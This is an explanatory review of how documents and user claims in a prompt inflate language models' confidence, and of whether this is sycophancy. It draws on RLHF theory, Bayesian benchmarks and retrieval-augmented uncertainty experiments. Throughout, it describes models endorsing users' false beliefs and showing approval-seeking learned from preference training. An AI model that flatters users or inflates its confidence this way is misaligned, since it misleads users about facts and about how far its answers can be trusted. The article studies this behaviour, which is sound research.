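# How text in the prompt inflates a language model's confidence, and whether this is a form of sycophancy

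## Two kinds of confidence and how far a source should move them

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write new text one small piece at a time. Its context is everything it receives before answering, including the user's words and any accompanying documents, search results or software outputs. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and adds them to the context. These documents can supply a fact the model lacks, but they can also cause confidence inflation, which is a rise in confidence larger than the information in the context warrants.

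Researchers have studied a similar failing more closely when the claim comes from the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as a model endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. They treat this as part of a broader process, in-context updating, in which a model revises its answers as new information enters the context. "Sycophancy toward text", which is not an established term, would mean the same deference to a document.

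Suppose someone asks a model for the name of Manchester United's stadium, with nothing else in the context, and it correctly answers "Old Trafford" with 70% confidence. That figure may be too high or too low, but no text has inflated it. If a page about eel migration precedes the question and the model gives the same answer, its confidence should still be 70%. A rise to 85% would be 15 points of inflation, even though the answer is right. If the page instead contains the claim that the club plays at Wembley Stadium, and the model still answers "Old Trafford", its confidence should drop somewhat because the page is evidence against that answer, and a rise would be inflation. If the model switches to "Wembley", its confidence is inflated if it exceeds what a page of that kind can support.

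The stadium example is adapted from *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. In the original, the page is true and the model is mistaken, because Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) assume the text is trustworthy. Under that assumption, a page that supports an unchanged answer should lower the model's uncertainty, one that contradicts the answer should raise it, and an unrelated one should leave it about the same. There is little disagreement about unrelated pages. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires that irrelevant passages change neither the answer nor the confidence.

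It is harder to decide how far a false page should move a model's confidence. Under the *NOVA* rules, the model should fall back on its own knowledge whenever any retrieved passage supports a wrong answer, since it cannot reliably establish which passage is correct. Shapira and colleagues would judge the update by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer turns out to be right, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. Their standard seems better for deciding whether a rise in confidence was warranted, because a model has no access to the answer key and so cannot use a rule that depends on it to decide how far to move.

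### Token-level, sampling-based and stated confidence

"Confidence" has two meanings in this literature. One is the probability that a model produces a given answer, which researchers can compute or estimate without asking the model about itself. The other is the figure the model gives when asked how sure it is.

Token-level confidence comes directly from the probabilities a model computes as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the answer letter. For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities: if "Old" gets 0.9 and "Trafford" then gets 0.8, the whole answer gets 0.72. Long answers therefore score low merely because they are long. To correct for this, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the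 geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.85 in this example. Measuring token-level confidence requires access to the probabilities, which several large commercial providers do not return.

Sampling-based confidence estimates the same quantity by asking the model the question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counting how often it gives each answer. If 14 of 20 replies are "Old Trafford", the confidence in that answer is 70%. Some versions of the method group replies that differ in wording but agree in meaning. The method works on any model but takes more computation, and small samples give coarse estimates. With four replies, the confidence can only change in steps of 25 percentage points.

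Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, usually as a percentage next to its answer. Papers often call it verbal or verbalized confidence. It can also be a hedge such as "probably", and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats such hedges as a separate signal, mapping each to a number. When models give percentages, they reuse a handful of them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct values across an entire dataset, and more than half were exactly 95%. With so few values, a small change in certainty may not show up at all, or may appear as a jump from 90% to 95%.

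These measures can disagree about a single answer, partly because a token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A comparison of a model's token-level confidence with and without a document therefore has to keep the instructions and answer format identical, or the result will reflect the format as well as the document.

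Token probability and sampling-based confidence can also differ when a model reasons in writing before it answers, as many models do. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the answer token as an almost deterministic readout of reasoning that has already settled on an answer. If a model's reasoning leads to Old Trafford in 12 of 20 attempts and to Wembley in the other 8, the final answer may have a token probability of 99% each time, while the sampling-based confidence in Old Trafford is 60%. The sampled figure is more informative here because it includes the uncertainty about which answer the reasoning will reach.

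Stated confidence is not simply the token probability put into words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced how the model Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. The internal signal forms around the end of the answer, before the model has to report it, and contains information about the reported figure that the token probabilities lack. They interpret this signal as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which could in principle be better or worse than the raw probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models' reliability, stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than token-probability confidence on the same items, and exceeded accuracy by even more. A document could plausibly raise one measure without changing the other, so the effect on each needs to be tested separately.

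### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this, with zero being perfect. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, usually ten, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

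AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%. Three of the first five are right, and two of the second five. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 90 − 60 = 30 points in the first group and 60 − 40 = 20 points in the second, which averages to an ECE of 0.25. The AUROC compares each of the five correct answers with each of the five incorrect ones, which makes 25 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the incorrect answer has higher confidence in 4. Ties count as half, so the AUROC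 is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

Suppose we add an irrelevant page to every question, and it raises each confidence by 9 points without changing any answer. The ECE rises to 0.34, but the AUROC stays at 0.60 because the answers are still ranked in the same order. If the page instead pushes all ten confidences to 90%, the ECE reaches 0.40 and the AUROC falls to 0.50, because confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The second change is worse for a user, who can learn to subtract 9 points from each confidence but cannot recover the lost ranking.

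Neither number is enough to detect inflation by itself. A model that is 60% confident in each answer and right 80% of the time is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.20. If an irrelevant page raises its confidence to 80% without changing its accuracy, the ECE drops to zero, and the model looks better calibrated even though the page gave it no reason to be more confident. Detecting inflation requires comparing confidence before and after the text was added and judging how much the text should have changed it.

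### Adoption, overconfidence and inflation from irrelevant text

Three effects tend to run together under phrases like "the model trusts its context too much".

Adoption means that the model switches to the answer the text proposes. Studies usually report it as the share of questions on which the model switched, which doesn't show how strongly the text pushed the model toward that answer. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) point out that a model switches only when the push toward the false answer exceeds its initial margin in favour of the true one.

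Log-odds are a convenient scale for measuring such pushes. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Suppose Old Trafford and Wembley are the only candidates and a page pushes a model toward Wembley by 1.25 in log-odds. A model that starts at 70% for Old Trafford drops to 40% and switches its answer, while one that starts at 90% drops to 72% and keeps its answer. Counting switches would make the first model look deferential and the second robust, even though the page moved both by the same amount.

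Overconfidence in an adopted answer depends on how much confidence the model reports after it switches. The switch itself can be reasonable. If the page comes from a reference work whose record would justify 84% confidence in Wembley, the model should switch and can reasonably report 84%, even though the answer is wrong, but 97% would be too high. A model can also adopt an answer without good reason and report only modest confidence in it. Measuring this overconfidence requires either some estimate of the source's reliability or a large number of answers whose accuracy can stand in for it.

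When irrelevant text inflates a model's confidence, the model isn't adopting an answer from the text, because the text proposes none. The eel page is the clearest example, since it has no connection to the question. RAG systems also return many passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, such as a history of Manchester United's shirts, and Liu and colleagues distinguish these from unconnected passages. An on-topic passage might contain a faint clue, so a small change in confidence in response to it is harder to criticize than a change in response to the eel page, which contains no clue.

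Even there, some apparent movement is only noise. Two sets of 20 samples from an unchanged model whose true rate is 70% will often differ by 10 points or more. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, hold that a reliable model's answers should change little when the added text contains no task-relevant evidence. When a study averages the absolute size of the changes, chance differences don't cancel, so the average is above zero even for a model that ignores the text. They estimate the average expected from chance alone by resampling the model's answers without any added text, then subtract it.

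### The Bayesian benchmark

We can call a rise in confidence too large only if we have a figure for how large it should be. Bayes' rule provides one, though not everyone accepts it as the standard for how a model should treat testimony.

Take a question with K options and a source that picks the right option with probability r. When the source errs, it is equally likely to land on any of the K − 1 wrong options. Suppose it picks option B. If B is right, the chance of that pick was r. If some other option is right, the chance was (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing the first chance by the second gives r(K − 1)/(1 − r), and Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds on B by this number. In log-odds the multiplication becomes an addition:

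shift = log[r(K − 1)/(1 − r)]

The shift does not depend on how likely B seemed beforehand. The starting odds already include the model's earlier opinion, so letting that opinion also change the source's weight would count it twice. The other options keep the same odds relative to one another.

Let K be 4, and let the model on its own give B a probability of 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7.

| Source is right | Odds on B multiply by | Shift in log-odds | B moves from 30% to |
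|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 57 | +4.04 | 96% |
| 80% | 12 | +2.48 | 84% |
| 50% | 3 | +1.10 | 56% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 30% |
| 10% | 1/3 | −1.10 | 12.5% |

A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions does no better than chance, so its pick is no more informative than the page about eels, and B should stay at 30%. A source that is right 10% of the time does worse than chance, so its choice of B is evidence against B. A source that is right 50% of the time still deserves a good deal of weight here, because its errors are spread across three options, while its correct picks all fall on one.

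The size of a shift does not by itself show whether a model is credulous, because the right shift depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model raises B to 60% after the 25% source picks it. Its log-odds rise from −0.85 to +0.41, a shift of about 1.25. The benchmark shift for that source is zero, so the whole increase is inflation. If the 80% source had picked B instead, the benchmark shift would have been 2.48, and the same move would have fallen short by about 1.25.

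Log-odds measure these shifts better than percentage points do. A shift of 1.25 in log-odds takes an option from 30% to 60%, but from 90% only to 97%, so percentage points would make a model that started at 90% look far more cautious than one that started at 30%. Independent pieces of evidence also add up on the log-odds scale. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time and both pick B should raise confidence in B to about 98%. If the second source copied the first, the right figure is still 84%.

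Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, use the four-option form of the rule, log[3r/(1 − r)], to judge models that read a source's stated accuracy. The rule applies to users as well as documents. A user who writes "I think it's B" is a source with their own accuracy, r, and on Shapira and colleagues' account, factual sycophancy means giving that assertion more weight than it deserves as evidence.

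How much a source's pick should count depends on the assumption that errors are uniform. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general form. The shift is log[r/(1 − r)] minus the logarithm of the probability that the source, when wrong, would make this particular mistake, so a pick should count more when the mistake is rarer. Suppose option B is a popular misconception and the 80% source picks B whenever it errs. Its choice of B then multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 12, and B should rise to 63% instead of 84%. Real documents do repeat popular errors, so the uniform version probably overstates how much they should count on questions where misconceptions are common.

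When text gives a probability instead of picking an option, the benchmark needs a different model of the source. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) considers a source that gives a chance s that a coin lands heads. A reader who thinks the source is right with probability r, and uninformative otherwise, should predict heads with probability rs + (1 − r)/2. If s is 90% and r is 50%, the prediction is 70%. Taking the source at its word means setting r to 1.

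Most pages come with no stated r, but we can run the formula backwards to find the reliability that would justify a given change in confidence. A model that moves B from 30% to 60% is treating its source as right 54% of the time, and one that moves it to 90% is treating its source as right about 88% of the time. We can then look for evidence on whether an anonymous web page is right that often.

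## Four explanations of why models believe what they read

Researchers have offered four explanations of why models give so much weight to text in the prompt. The model may favor answers that the user will approve of. It may accept new information too readily, whoever supplies it. It may be swayed by text that looks rigorous. Or it may have learned that text supplied with a question is usually relevant and true. Most of the evidence concerns which answer a model gives, not how confident it is, so all four explanations have to be extended somewhat to cover confidence inflation.

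### Approval-seeking

Developers often finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly and the chat model will learn to agree.

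*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) looked for that preference in 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would prefer a reply, other things being equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out for testing, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its effect was modest, as no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised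 that chance.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the endorsing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

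Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference like this makes a model more sycophantic. (Itai Shapira is also the first author of *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which gives approval a much smaller role.) In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct it. It follows that training multiplies the odds of agreement by

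m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing replies and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones.

Say the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before RLHF, and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting reply. With β at 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.7 and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65% of the time. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% when β is 1. RLHF can therefore turn a small bias into a large one, but mainly on questions where the model was already unsure.

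The bias itself has to come from the people who compare replies. When training pushes only weakly, it favours agreement if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under the standard reward model, they do if the log-odds of people preferring agreement to correction, averaged over all such pairs, are positive. The average can be negative even when people prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose an agreeing reply is compared with ten corrections, and people prefer it 60% of the time against nine of them but only 1% of the time against the tenth. They prefer the agreeing reply in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so training would push the model towards correction.

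Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This suggests that preference training makes models more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, although the one RLHF-trained model they checked was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

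They conjecture that raters favour agreement because someone who both writes a prompt and rates the replies may share the mistake in the prompt, and so prefer the reply that repeats it. If so, having other people rate the replies should reduce the bias, but they did not test this.

The evidence for approval-seeking is weaker for factual questions than for flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training probably contributed. When they used Claude 2's preference model to choose among a test model's replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested.

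The theory also doesn't directly cover documents. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia define sycophancy in terms of a position that the user's message states or implies, so a false web page that the user has never endorsed falls outside their definition. A defender could reply that someone who pastes in a page seems to trust it, and that agreeing with the page is a way of agreeing with them. Even then, deference should weaken when the user has no connection to the page and will not see the answer.

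### Overweighted updating

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that the usual account, which they call social reward hacking, puts too much emphasis on approval. A user who writes "I think it's Wembley" is both the source of a claim and the audience for the answer. Approval-seeking depends on the user as audience, but they argue that the user matters mainly as a source. In their view, the remark is weak evidence, and the model revises its answer as it would for a claim from anywhere else, but by too much.

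This explanation predicts that deference to users and deference to documents rise and fall together. A change that makes a model resist mistaken users should also make it resist documents, including accurate ones. The approval-seeking explanation predicts no such link, since training could remove approval-seeking without affecting how a model reads. A correlation across different models would not settle the matter, because a model that is more confident in its own answers will defer less to both users and documents. A better test is to alter a single model and see whether both kinds of deference change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that they did, and that deference to users hardly changed when they told models that only a private grader would see the answer.

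They describe factual sycophancy as a lapse in epistemic vigilance, the ability to judge both who is speaking and whether what they say holds up, but they do not explain why the weight is too high. They also do not explain why models followed an unsupported claim slightly more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Approval-seeking could explain the difference, but so could treating users as better informed about their own questions than third parties are.

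They also don't extend the account to every kind of sycophancy. They found no consistent evidence that overpraising a user's work or validating their moral views shares a mechanism with factual sycophancy. Approval-seeking could therefore still explain flattery, even if it mostly fails to explain factual sycophancy.

### Surface credibility

Suppose an analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, based on a sample of 2,400. That interval is impossible because a sample of that size gives one about 3.5 points wide. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models nearly always caught this error when they reviewed the claim alone. But when they had to reconcile several sources, they gave the analyst most of the extra weight they would have given for valid statistics.

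They attribute this to a "methodology-register gate", meaning that a source gains influence if it is written in the plausible language of analysis, whether or not its numbers could be true. They distinguish this from sycophancy because the influence depends on how the source is presented, not on what the user wants. They also found that technical jargon gave a source little more influence than a bare assertion when it did not suit the question. Apparently, the models were influenced by whether the method fitted the task, which is reasonable, but did not check the numbers against the method.

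Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn from published text to trust what they read. In such text, analytical vocabulary is a good sign of quality and the statistics are almost always consistent, so a model gains little in training from checking them. They did not test this. They also suggest that models that learn from human preferences may inherit human biases, such as people's tendency to find flawed explanations more convincing when they contain irrelevant neuroscience. In that case, trusting text that looks credible would share an origin with approval-seeking, even though it has nothing to do with pleasing the user.

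*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examines whether models track what is true or what sounds true. The prompt contains examples that are obviously true or obviously false (such as "The Renaissance began in Japan"), and the test claims are surprising truths or common misconceptions. During pretraining, the initial stage in which models learn to predict text, they switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, so more pretraining did not steadily improve their ability to separate the two. This result is about how plausible a claim is rather than how a source is written, so it supports Pradhan and Goley only indirectly.

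The surface credibility explanation makes two predictions that can be tested separately. Changing a source's style should change its influence even if the quality of the evidence stays the same, and weakening the evidence without changing the style should have little effect.

### Default trust

Several groups have each made part of the case for default trust. The argument is that text supplied with a question is usually relevant and true, so a model that learns to trust it will usually be right.

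Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, added passages about unrelated topics to trivia questions and found that accuracy fell in all six models they tested. It fell from 70.8% to 57.9% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 74.9% to 72.7% for Gemma 2 9B. The four models they examined more closely usually reported more confidence with a correct passage than with an irrelevant one, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The researchers suspect that models rarely see irrelevant context in training and learn to trust whatever context they get, but they did not examine the training data.

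Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, varied the training data for small language models, which they trained from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. When each document stated a fact only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to take them from the context. When each document repeated its facts in different words, the models learned to do both. The repeated statements always agreed, so copying from earlier in the document always gave the right answer. These models then followed false biographies in the context, even about people whose details they had learned with high confidence.

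Kim and colleagues then falsified 1% of the facts in the opening paragraphs. Copying was now right only 99% of the time, so recall was better for any fact the model could recall more reliably than that. During training, the models came to rely on recall over copying. They also lost much of their ability to use the context, and correctly answered just 31.5% of questions about people who appeared only there. That figure rose to 84.0% when a few people appeared often in the training data and most appeared rarely, as in real text. Those models relied on recall for the people who appeared often and on the context for the rest.

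Larger models follow a similar pattern. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that the odds of following the context fell by 31–40% with each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity. Default trust therefore seems to be strong where a model knows little and to weaken as it knows more, roughly as a sensible reader's trust would.

It is less clear that this trust comes from ordinary text. At the end of pretraining, the model Pythia-6.9B followed false context only 5% of the time and kept to what it had learned 87% of the time. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies to instructions, it followed the context 78% of the time. Olmo-7B's rate of following the context rose from 39% to 72%. Kim and colleagues point out that instruction data usually encourages faithfulness to the context. If default trust explains how chat models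 behave, much of it probably comes from instruction tuning. Imitating examples involves no reward for approval, though the examples could lean towards agreement.

In a related explanation, *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) connects models' failure to challenge harmful beliefs with accommodation, the conversational habit of going along with what a speaker takes for granted.

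### Which explanations can be true together

The explanations partly answer different questions. Overweighted updating describes what a model does with a claim, while approval-seeking and default trust are possible accounts of how training taught it to do that. Surface credibility is about which text gets the extra weight. A model could learn from instruction data to trust its context, learn from human raters to trust users a little more, and be swayed most by text that reads like analysis. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad present their view as a complement to the research on human preferences.

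Approval-seeking can mean that a model actively aims to please whoever will judge its answer, or that RLHF has left it with a habit of endorsing the user's claims. Hiding the answer from the user is a good test of the aim. It is a poor test of the habit because, in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's theory, the reward depends only on the prompt and the reply, so the model need not keep track of an audience. Comparing a model before and after preference training is a better way to test for the habit.

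The closest evidence comes from *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which found that most models relied more on documents than on users, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) strengthened this preference. This finding is hard to reconcile with approval-seeking as the main explanation, although post-training includes much more than RLHF.

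Overweighted updating and surface credibility are hard to tell apart when the prompt states how reliable a source is. If a model gives more weight to a source described as right 90% of the time, it may be weighing the evidence or just responding to a reassuring phrase. A better test varies something the model has to infer, such as whether a confidence interval is possible.

An irrelevant page, like the one about eels, could separate default trust from the other explanations, which could not easily account for a rise in confidence after reading it. On the subject of the stadium, the page contains no claim for the model to overweight, no opinion for it to endorse, and no conclusion for a rigorous style to support. Default trust could still raise confidence. If passages in training usually contained the answer to the question that came with them, the presence of a passage might make any answer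 seem well supported. This idea goes beyond what Liu, Jain and colleagues propose, and their accuracy figures do not show whether confidence rose.

| Test | Approval-seeking | Overweighted updating | Surface credibility | Default trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user neither makes the claim nor sees the answer | Deference weakens | Deference persists | Deference persists if the style is the same | Deference persists |
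| A change makes the model defer less to users | Deference to documents need not change | Deference to documents also falls | No clear prediction | Deference to documents falls if the change lowers trust in all supplied text |
| A source keeps its style but its numbers become impossible | No clear prediction | Influence falls if the model notices | Influence hardly changes | Influence falls only if training included such errors |
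| Context in the training data is wrong more often | No change | No clear prediction | Style matters less only if it stops indicating quality | Deference falls, most of all for well-known facts |
| An unrelated page comes before the question | No change in confidence | No change in confidence | No change in confidence | Confidence may rise |

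## Whether text lowers measured uncertainty when it carries no information

An unrelated page gives a model no reason to become more or less sure of an answer, so it offers the cleanest test of confidence inflation. Soudani and colleagues ran a version of this test by asking two models thousands of factual questions, first with no document and then with a passage picked at random from the collection they were searching. Average uncertainty usually fell with the random passage. They concluded that existing measures give lower uncertainty whenever a document is present, without properly accounting for its relevance. That is true of most of their averages, but the averages include questions on which the model changed its answer, and most of the fall came from those questions.

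### How the experiment measured uncertainty

The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches; TriviaQA, a set of trivia from the web; and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. Llama2-chat and Mistral-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each, answered about 3,000 questions from each dataset. In separate runs, they also received the passage known to contain the answer, or passages from three search methods. BM25 matches the words of the question, Contriever compares meanings with a neural network, and the third method reorders BM25's results with another neural network.

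For each prompt, Soudani and colleagues sampled ten replies and calculated the model's uncertainty in several ways. Predictive entropy (PE) is the average negative logarithm of the replies' probabilities:

PE = −(1/10) × [ln P(reply 1) + … + ln P(reply 10)]

Each P is the product of the reply's token probabilities. PE is 0.69 if every reply has a probability of 50%, and 2.3 if every reply has 10%. PE treats "Old Trafford" and "It's Old Trafford" as separate replies, which can make a model look less certain than it is. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping replies that mean the same thing, adding up the probabilities in each group, and averaging the negative logarithms of the totals.

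Other measures depend only on how much the ten replies agree, not on the probabilities. One roughly counts the distinct meanings among the replies. A classifier scores how similar each pair of replies is, and a formula turns the scores into a number that is 1 if all ten replies mean the same thing and 10 if each means something different.

These are the averages for PopQA:

| Model and measure | No document | Random passage | Passage from Contriever | Right passage |
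|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.19 |
| Llama2-chat, distinct meanings | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| Mistral, distinct meanings | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.08 |

If we convert Llama2-chat's predictive entropy into probabilities, a typical reply had a probability of about 28% with no document, 33% with a random passage and 71% with the right passage. For Mistral, the figures were 22%, 39% and 60%. The random passages did not make the models more accurate.

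Results were less consistent on the other datasets. On TriviaQA, the random passage raised predictive entropy from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama2-chat and from 0.96 to 1.08 for Mistral, although the number of distinct meanings fell for both. On Natural Questions, predictive entropy barely changed for Llama2-chat (1.98 to 1.92) but fell from 1.98 to 1.28 for Mistral.

Some of the fall in measured uncertainty may come from a change in the instructions rather than from the passage. Without a document, the model was asked only to answer the question. With one, it was instructed that it "MUST respond with an answer (max 10 tokens)", using the document or its own memory. Shorter replies tend to have higher probabilities and less room to vary. The comparison between a random passage and the right one avoids this problem, because only the passage changed.

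Mistral's results on PopQA also look odd. Its ten replies to each question had about four distinct meanings on average with no document, but only 1.08 with a random passage, the same as with the passage that contains the answer. Random passages can't have supplied the answers to thousands of obscure questions, so something else must have made the replies nearly unanimous. Mistral may have kept replying that the document did not contain the answer. Soudani and colleagues do not report the replies, but if this is what happened, the low figure reflects repeated refusals rather than confidence in an answer.

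### The five axioms

Three of Soudani and colleagues' five axioms cover supporting, contradicting and unrelated pages when the model keeps its answer. The other two cover answers that change.

If a model already answers "Old Trafford" and then reads a page that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty should fall (axiom 1). It usually did in such cases. For example, Llama2-chat's predictive entropy fell from 1.24 to 0.34 on PopQA with the right passage. The main exceptions were on TriviaQA, where uncertainty sometimes rose slightly, such as from 0.70 to 0.75 with BM25 passages.

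If the model answers "Wembley" on its own and switches to "Old Trafford" after reading the page, it should be less uncertain about the new answer than it was about the old one (axiom 3). Both models met this requirement on every dataset.

They did much worse when the final answer was wrong. A model that sticks to "Wembley" although the page names Old Trafford should become more uncertain (axiom 2). On Natural Questions with the right passage, the number of distinct meanings in Llama2-chat's replies instead fell from 2.34 to 1.22, and its predictive entropy hardly changed. A model that switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley" after reading a page that supports Old Trafford should also become more uncertain (axiom 4). On PopQA with passages from BM25, the number of distinct meanings in these cases fell from 2.59 to 1.45. Predictive entropy on TriviaQA did rise as the axiom requires, from 0.95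 to 1.33.

The main version of these tests compared the model's answers with the answer key and assumed, without checking the document, that the document agreed with the key. This assumption is reasonable for the passage known to contain the answer, but a passage found by search may support a wrong answer. If a model reads that the club plays at Wembley and becomes more confident in "Wembley", it has not ignored a contradiction. The comparison also required identical wording, so it could have marked "Old Trafford stadium" as wrong when the key was "Old Trafford".

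In a second version, a classifier judged whether the passage contradicted the answer, and the results were similar. When Llama2-chat kept an answer that the right passage contradicted, its predictive entropy on Natural Questions fell from 1.71 to 1.17, and the number of distinct meanings fell from 2.24 to 1.19. The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be the same as the answer key's, so the failure on contradicted answers seems real.

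The agreement measures did worse than predictive entropy. With passages from Contriever, predictive entropy rose on 42–48% of the questions where Llama2-chat kept a wrong answer, slightly below chance. The number of distinct meanings among its answers rose on only 7–24% of them. Documents made the model repeat its answers more consistently, even when those answers were wrong. AUROC often fell when the models had a document other than the right one, meaning that uncertainty became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Soudani and colleagues also derive a correction that recovers much of the loss.

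### Answers that did not change

Axiom 5, the rule for unrelated pages, tests whether irrelevant text inflates confidence. The table compares the change in predictive entropy for all questions with the change for questions where the random passage left the answer unchanged.

| Model and dataset | All questions | Unchanged answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, Natural Questions | 1.98 → 1.92 | 2.07 → 2.25 |
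| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 1.14 → 1.42 | 0.87 → 1.16 |
| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 1.29 → 1.11 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 1.98 → 1.28 | 2.23 → 1.78 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 → 1.08 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 → 0.94 | 1.01 → 1.09 |

When the answer stayed the same, uncertainty rose in five of the six cases, though the rise for Mistral on PopQA was not statistically significant. The random passage seems to have acted mostly as a mild distraction that lowered confidence.

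Soudani and colleagues count most of these results as failures of axiom 5 because they treat any statistically significant change as a failure. Statistical significance is a poor test of whether two numbers are about equal. Under this test, Llama2-chat fails on PopQA for a rise of 0.01, while Mistral passes on the same dataset even though the number of distinct meanings rose from 1.22 to 1.45.

On PopQA, then, the whole fall in average predictive entropy must have come from questions where the answer changed. On questions where Llama2-chat's answer stayed the same, predictive entropy rose from 0.90 to 0.91. If the random passage changed half of the model's answers, entropy on that half must have fallen from 1.68 to 1.31 to produce the overall averages.

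A fall of this kind is hard to interpret, because predictive entropy measures how spread out a model's replies are, not how confident it is in a particular answer. Suppose a model's replies are split among four stadiums. If it is then given a page about eels and replies ten times that the page does not mention a stadium, its entropy is much lower, but it is no more confident in any stadium. If it instead repeatedly gave a name taken from the page, its confidence in a baseless answer would have risen. The averages do not distinguish these cases. Some answers counted as changed may also be the same answer in different words.

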